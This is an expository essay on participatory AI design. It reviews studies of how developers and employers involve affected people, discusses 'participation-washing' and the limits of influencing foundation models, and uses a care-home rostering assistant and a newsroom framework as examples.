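*RelAItionship Building* (2025), a review of how participatory AI projects recruit people, lists 24 that involved the people who use a system to make decisions and 14 that involved the people those decisions are about. In a workplace, this could mean asking the manager who plans the shifts but not the staff who work them. Another review, cited by Elmqvist and colleagues, sorted projects by Arnstein's ladder and found that most inform or consult people without sharing control. In one exception, 412 Food Rescue, participants set the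 algorithm's weights.

### Commercial developers involve people late

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official guidance with what AI developers do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, 26 of which recommended participation partly to rebalance decision-making power. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them.

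When asked why they involved stakeholders, 58% of the developers chose understanding people's needs and 28% chose meeting legal requirements, but only 11% chose giving agency to the people affected. Although 32% said their system affected people who don't use it, only 11% involved such people.

None of the ten interviewees said that users or other affected people had helped set a system's objective. Nearly all said that management, either their own or the customer's, had set it. Three used outside input to check whether the objective was worth pursuing, which is the closest the study comes to a right to stop a project. Most involvement came later, typically in prototype and usability tests. One interviewee had identified serious risks for a vulnerable group and said that management responded only to the danger of bad publicity.

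The sample was mostly male and British, and it probably attracted people interested in participation. Developers who are less interested may well involve people even less.

If employees' own management orders an AI system and sets its objective, employees need to influence management before it places the order. They don't necessarily need any influence over the developer.

### A more favourable map of 131 projects

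*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) gives a much more favourable picture. It maps 131 projects, mainly from public, civic and humanitarian settings. People helped formulate the problem in 85 projects (65%), and communities led 39 of the projects, but participation in building the model was rare.

The contrast with the earlier review probably comes more from which projects were chosen than from any progress since 2023. Mushkani included a project only if public documents showed some way for people to influence decisions, left out those that just tested a product on users, and warns against reading the map as a census. Helping to formulate a problem can also mean much less than deciding what a system is for.

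| Review | Purpose | Design | Stopping the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (80 papers) | 8 projects aimed to let participants shape it | All 80 opened the interface, 8 the model | None let participants rule out AI |
| Kallina and colleagues (130 survey responses, 10 interviews) | No interviewee set objectives jointly with users | 42% tested prototypes and 41% usability with outsiders | No count; 3 interviewees checked whether to pursue an objective |
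| Mushkani (131 projects) | 85 had participation in formulating the problem | 24 had it in design, 16 in model training, 9 in model development | No count |

Some projects do let participants decide whether to use AI at all. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes workshops on how the media report gender-related violence that gave participants this choice. They came up with many ideas for tools but also worried that AI would make stories alike and spread false information. One participant hoped people would learn enough from discussing the coverage that they wouldn't need an AI system.

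People can also refuse if they control something the developer needs. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) reports that the community then kept the recordings from companies because it wanted any technology built on them to benefit Māori people first.

### Participation as cover

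If people mostly comment on details, an organisation could invite them simply to make a finished decision look shared. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". Together with the paper by Birhane and colleagues, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Participation" can mean clicking on pictures that train somebody's model, attending a short workshop, or working with developers for years as a partner.
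2. Technology companies make money by selling the same product in many places at little extra cost. A real partnership costs time and money in each new place, so companies have a reason to prefer the cheaper kinds.
3. A cheap consultation tends to come after the main decisions. Where it is a condition for approval, as with workshops for building permits in some cities, experts may hold it and ignore what people say.
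4. As Arnstein warned, the organisation can still claim that it heard everyone, which makes its decision look legitimate and harder to challenge.
5. Participants may then be worse off than if nobody had asked them, because they have given up their time and weakened their own case against the decision.

Birhane and colleagues cite British colonial rule in Africa as a precedent for the fourth step. Colonial governments ruled through local chiefs and used the chiefs' authority to present their own rule as legitimate.

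Even participants with real control over a project can lose the benefits of their work. More than 400 volunteers from over 20 countries built translation resources for African languages and voted on their own meeting agendas. Birhane and colleagues point out that companies could use these resources in their products and give nothing back.

Neither paper measures how often participation serves as cover. The reviews support the third step, since developers often involve people late and on minor points. The fourth step is less certain. At Infopro Digital, for example, the consultation only made staff representatives angrier. An empty consultation may convince outsiders more easily, such as customers or regulators, who know only that it took place.

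### Whether a little participation is better than none

People who run short consultations often defend them as an improvement on no participation. One practitioner interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that this was "better than nothing".

Two hours can be enough for participants to catch a mistake. For example, a nurse at the care home who sees a prototype roster might notice that the program counts the handover between shifts as rest. The home could correct this even if the program's purpose was never open to discussion. *The Right to AI* (2025), which draws on nine participatory projects, reports that early involvement can reveal cultural or ethical problems before they become entrenched. This argument is strongest for errors that the organisation also wants to fix, and weaker where a correction costs money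 or embarrasses a manager. Eight of the ten developers Kallina and colleagues interviewed saw possible conflicts between their company's commercial interests and what stakeholders might say.

Another reply is that refusing all imperfect participation leaves the decisions to designers. A group that refuses to take part without a veto may wait years while engineers decide everything without it. Birhane and colleagues largely accept this, since they want participation in AI to grow despite their criticism.

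*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* objects that some participation is worse than none, for example when it exploits participants or replaces a better process. Whether a workshop does harm therefore depends largely on what would happen without it. If the care home holds a workshop and then negotiates with the works council as usual, the nurses lose two hours at most. But they lose bargaining power if management tells the works council that staff have already approved the system in a workshop.

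An organisation can make such misuse harder by recording what it did with people's input. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) observes that frameworks for governing AI rarely tie input to changes in a system. It proposes a "Participation Ledger", a record of what people contributed and how it influenced the system, which would remain usable after a change of supplier. In the care home, even a list of each suggestion, the decision on it and the reason would help, because a manager would find it hard to claim to have listened if the list showed thirty suggestions and no changes.

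### What staff can change in a model their employer buys

An employer can share only the decisions it controls. Most organisations buy access to a general-purpose model (a "foundation model") trained by a large company, rather than training their own. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that such models have a "participatory ceiling", meaning that affected communities can't meaningfully shape a model intended for almost every purpose.

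Part of the problem is knowing whom to ask. A company that writes rostering software knows its product will affect shift workers. The developer of a general model can't list all the model's uses, let alone the people they affect, and isn't accountable to any particular hospital or newsroom.

Developers collect some outside input. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train the model to give answers that people prefer. Suresh and colleagues count this as consultation, because the developer decides what a good answer is. The AI company Anthropic went further and let about 1,000 American adults propose principles for a model and vote on them. But participants in such exercises have no guarantee that their votes will affect the model, and no clear way to find out whether they did.

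A single care home has no realistic influence at this stage, but it can decide a great deal about how it uses the model. Suppose it buys an AI assistant to help with the roster.

| Part of the system | Who controls it | What staff could realistically settle |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and training objective | Supplier | Nothing directly, though they can press the home to choose another model |
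| New versions of the model | Mostly the supplier | Which tests a new version must pass before the home relies on it |
| Instructions | Care home | What the assistant should consider and which tasks it should refuse |
| Data access | Care home | Whether it can read sick-leave records or only contracts and requests |
| Permissions | Care home | Whether it may publish a roster or only draft one |
| Monitoring | Both | Who reads the logs, and which errors lead the home to switch it off |

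Instructions are easy for staff to write, but they are the least reliable safeguard because a model may misinterpret or fail to follow them. If nurses don't want sick days to count against anyone, the home should block the assistant's access to sick-day records instead of telling it to disregard them. The home could also have the assistant collect requests and use an ordinary scheduling program to make the roster. Staff could then negotiate how much weight the program gives to short rests and refused requests.

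New versions of the assistant need regular checks, because a supplier can change how it behaves even if nobody at the home changes a setting. Nurses who know the ward could do this with almost no knowledge of AI, by keeping a few dozen difficult conflicts from past rosters and testing how each version handles them.

An organisation that runs an openly available model on its own computers can also train it further and choose when to update it. The adapted model still inherits the original's limitations, including its biases. Few care homes could run and train a model themselves.

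The supplier isn't always the main obstacle. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who use AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. Doctors kept the final decision, whereas bank staff had to explain automated loan refusals to customers. The banks could presumably have given staff more power over these decisions without retraining any model.

Suresh and colleagues see the best opportunities for participation in what is built on top of the general model. This could be an individual application, such as the care home's assistant, or a shared layer for a whole field, such as clinical care or journalism, where organisations could develop common tools and rules. Twenty care homes that agree on the same tests and contract terms are more likely to get a supplier's attention than one acting alone. The Nordic graphic workers tried something similar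 in the UTOPIA project when they wrote requirements for a publisher's software.

### What journalists in one newsroom wanted to decide

Journalism is a good example because newsrooms have strict professional standards but mostly depend on outside suppliers for AI. For *Gradual Voluntary Participation*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) interviewed ten people at an independent local newsroom in continental Europe, including its director and its social media manager.

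The interviewees cared more about rules than technical settings. They wanted a say in which uses of AI the newsroom permits, when it has to tell readers it used AI, how journalists should check AI-generated text, and what happens when something goes wrong. A newsroom can decide nearly all of this itself, whichever model it buys. The participatory ceiling may therefore matter less to staff than to researchers, although the journalists may have asked only for what they thought possible.

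The journalists disagreed about giving feedback to suppliers. One who had experimented with several AI tools wanted to tell technology companies directly what went wrong. A colleague would do this only in paid working time, and another did not consider it part of a journalist's job. Eight of the ten set conditions for taking part at all. They also wanted training, but one said that being always on call made it very hard to find time.

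Sorrentino and colleagues used the interviews to develop a framework in the form of a grid. One side shows how deeply people are involved, from defining policies and shaping work processes to co-designing tools and building lasting shared infrastructure. The other shows how far their involvement reaches, from one newsroom to several, the whole industry and the public. People aren't expected to move from one end to the other, as they are on Arnstein's ladder. A court reporter might help write her newsroom's rule on AI-generated headlines and take no further part, while the technology editor develops tests with other newsrooms.

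The framework also contains five principles:

- Journalists get recognition for taking part but are free to decline.
- The newsroom regularly reviews whether its use of AI still fits its values.
- Training deals with the decisions that people actually face.
- Journalists can always overrule the AI.
- Records show how the newsroom reached a decision and who is responsible for it.

Voluntary participation lets people with heavy workloads opt out, but it gives more influence to those with time to spare. If only enthusiasts turn up, the rules may favour them. The newsroom could reduce this problem by counting meetings as working time, as some interviewees wanted.

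A greater weakness, which Sorrentino and colleagues acknowledge, is that managers can ignore the framework without consequence. A grid of possible forms of participation would not have helped the journalists at Infopro, whose management refused to negotiate even a charter. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, warns that participation can leave authority with those who already hold it, or even help to legitimise that authority.

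Nobody has yet tested the framework in a working newsroom. The interviewers also asked specifically about newsroom rules, training and feedback to suppliers, so the answers unsurprisingly fell under these three headings.

### Which projects get published

The reviews can count only projects that somebody wrote up, and researchers have more reason to write up a success. Suppose 30 out of 100 projects lead to a useful change. If researchers publish 80% of these and 20% of the others, 24 successes and 14 failures appear in print. A reviewer would conclude that 63% of projects work, when the true figure is 30%.

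Researcher-led projects also differ from ordinary workplaces. Researchers bring funding and experience in running workshops, and they usually want participation to succeed. A care home manager dealing with repeated staff shortages may get worse results from the same method. Mushkani notes that projects are easier to find if they have communications staff or must report to funders. The map's searches mainly used English and German sources, and half of the projects are in North America and Europe.

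The bias can also make participation look weaker than it is. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* searched the proceedings of computing conferences for terms such as "participatory" and "co-design". That search is unlikely to find Deutsche Telekom's agreement with its works council, which gives employee representatives more power than most of the 80 projects gave their participants. The finding that only eight projects gave participants a say in the system's purpose therefore describes research presented at these conferences, and may not apply to workplaces with strong unions or works councils.

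Studies also tend to end too early. The researchers interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* mentioned pressure to publish quickly, projects that last a single semester, and funding that runs out. *WeBuildAI*, for example, was published before the food charity had used its algorithm for real donations. It is hard to tell how long participation usually lasts, because Mushkani found an end date for only 29 of the 131 projects, partly because 79 are listed as still active.

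Birhane and colleagues rightly add that many benefits of participation, such as a sense of empowerment, develop slowly and are hard to measure. A researcher could still call the organisation a year later and ask whether it uses the system and whether participants still have a say.

Sloane and colleagues want a searchable database of design failures, especially failures of participation. Organisations have little incentive to contribute, since few want to reveal that they ignored their staff. Unions and works councils might be better sources, because they often keep records of what they asked for and how the employer responded.
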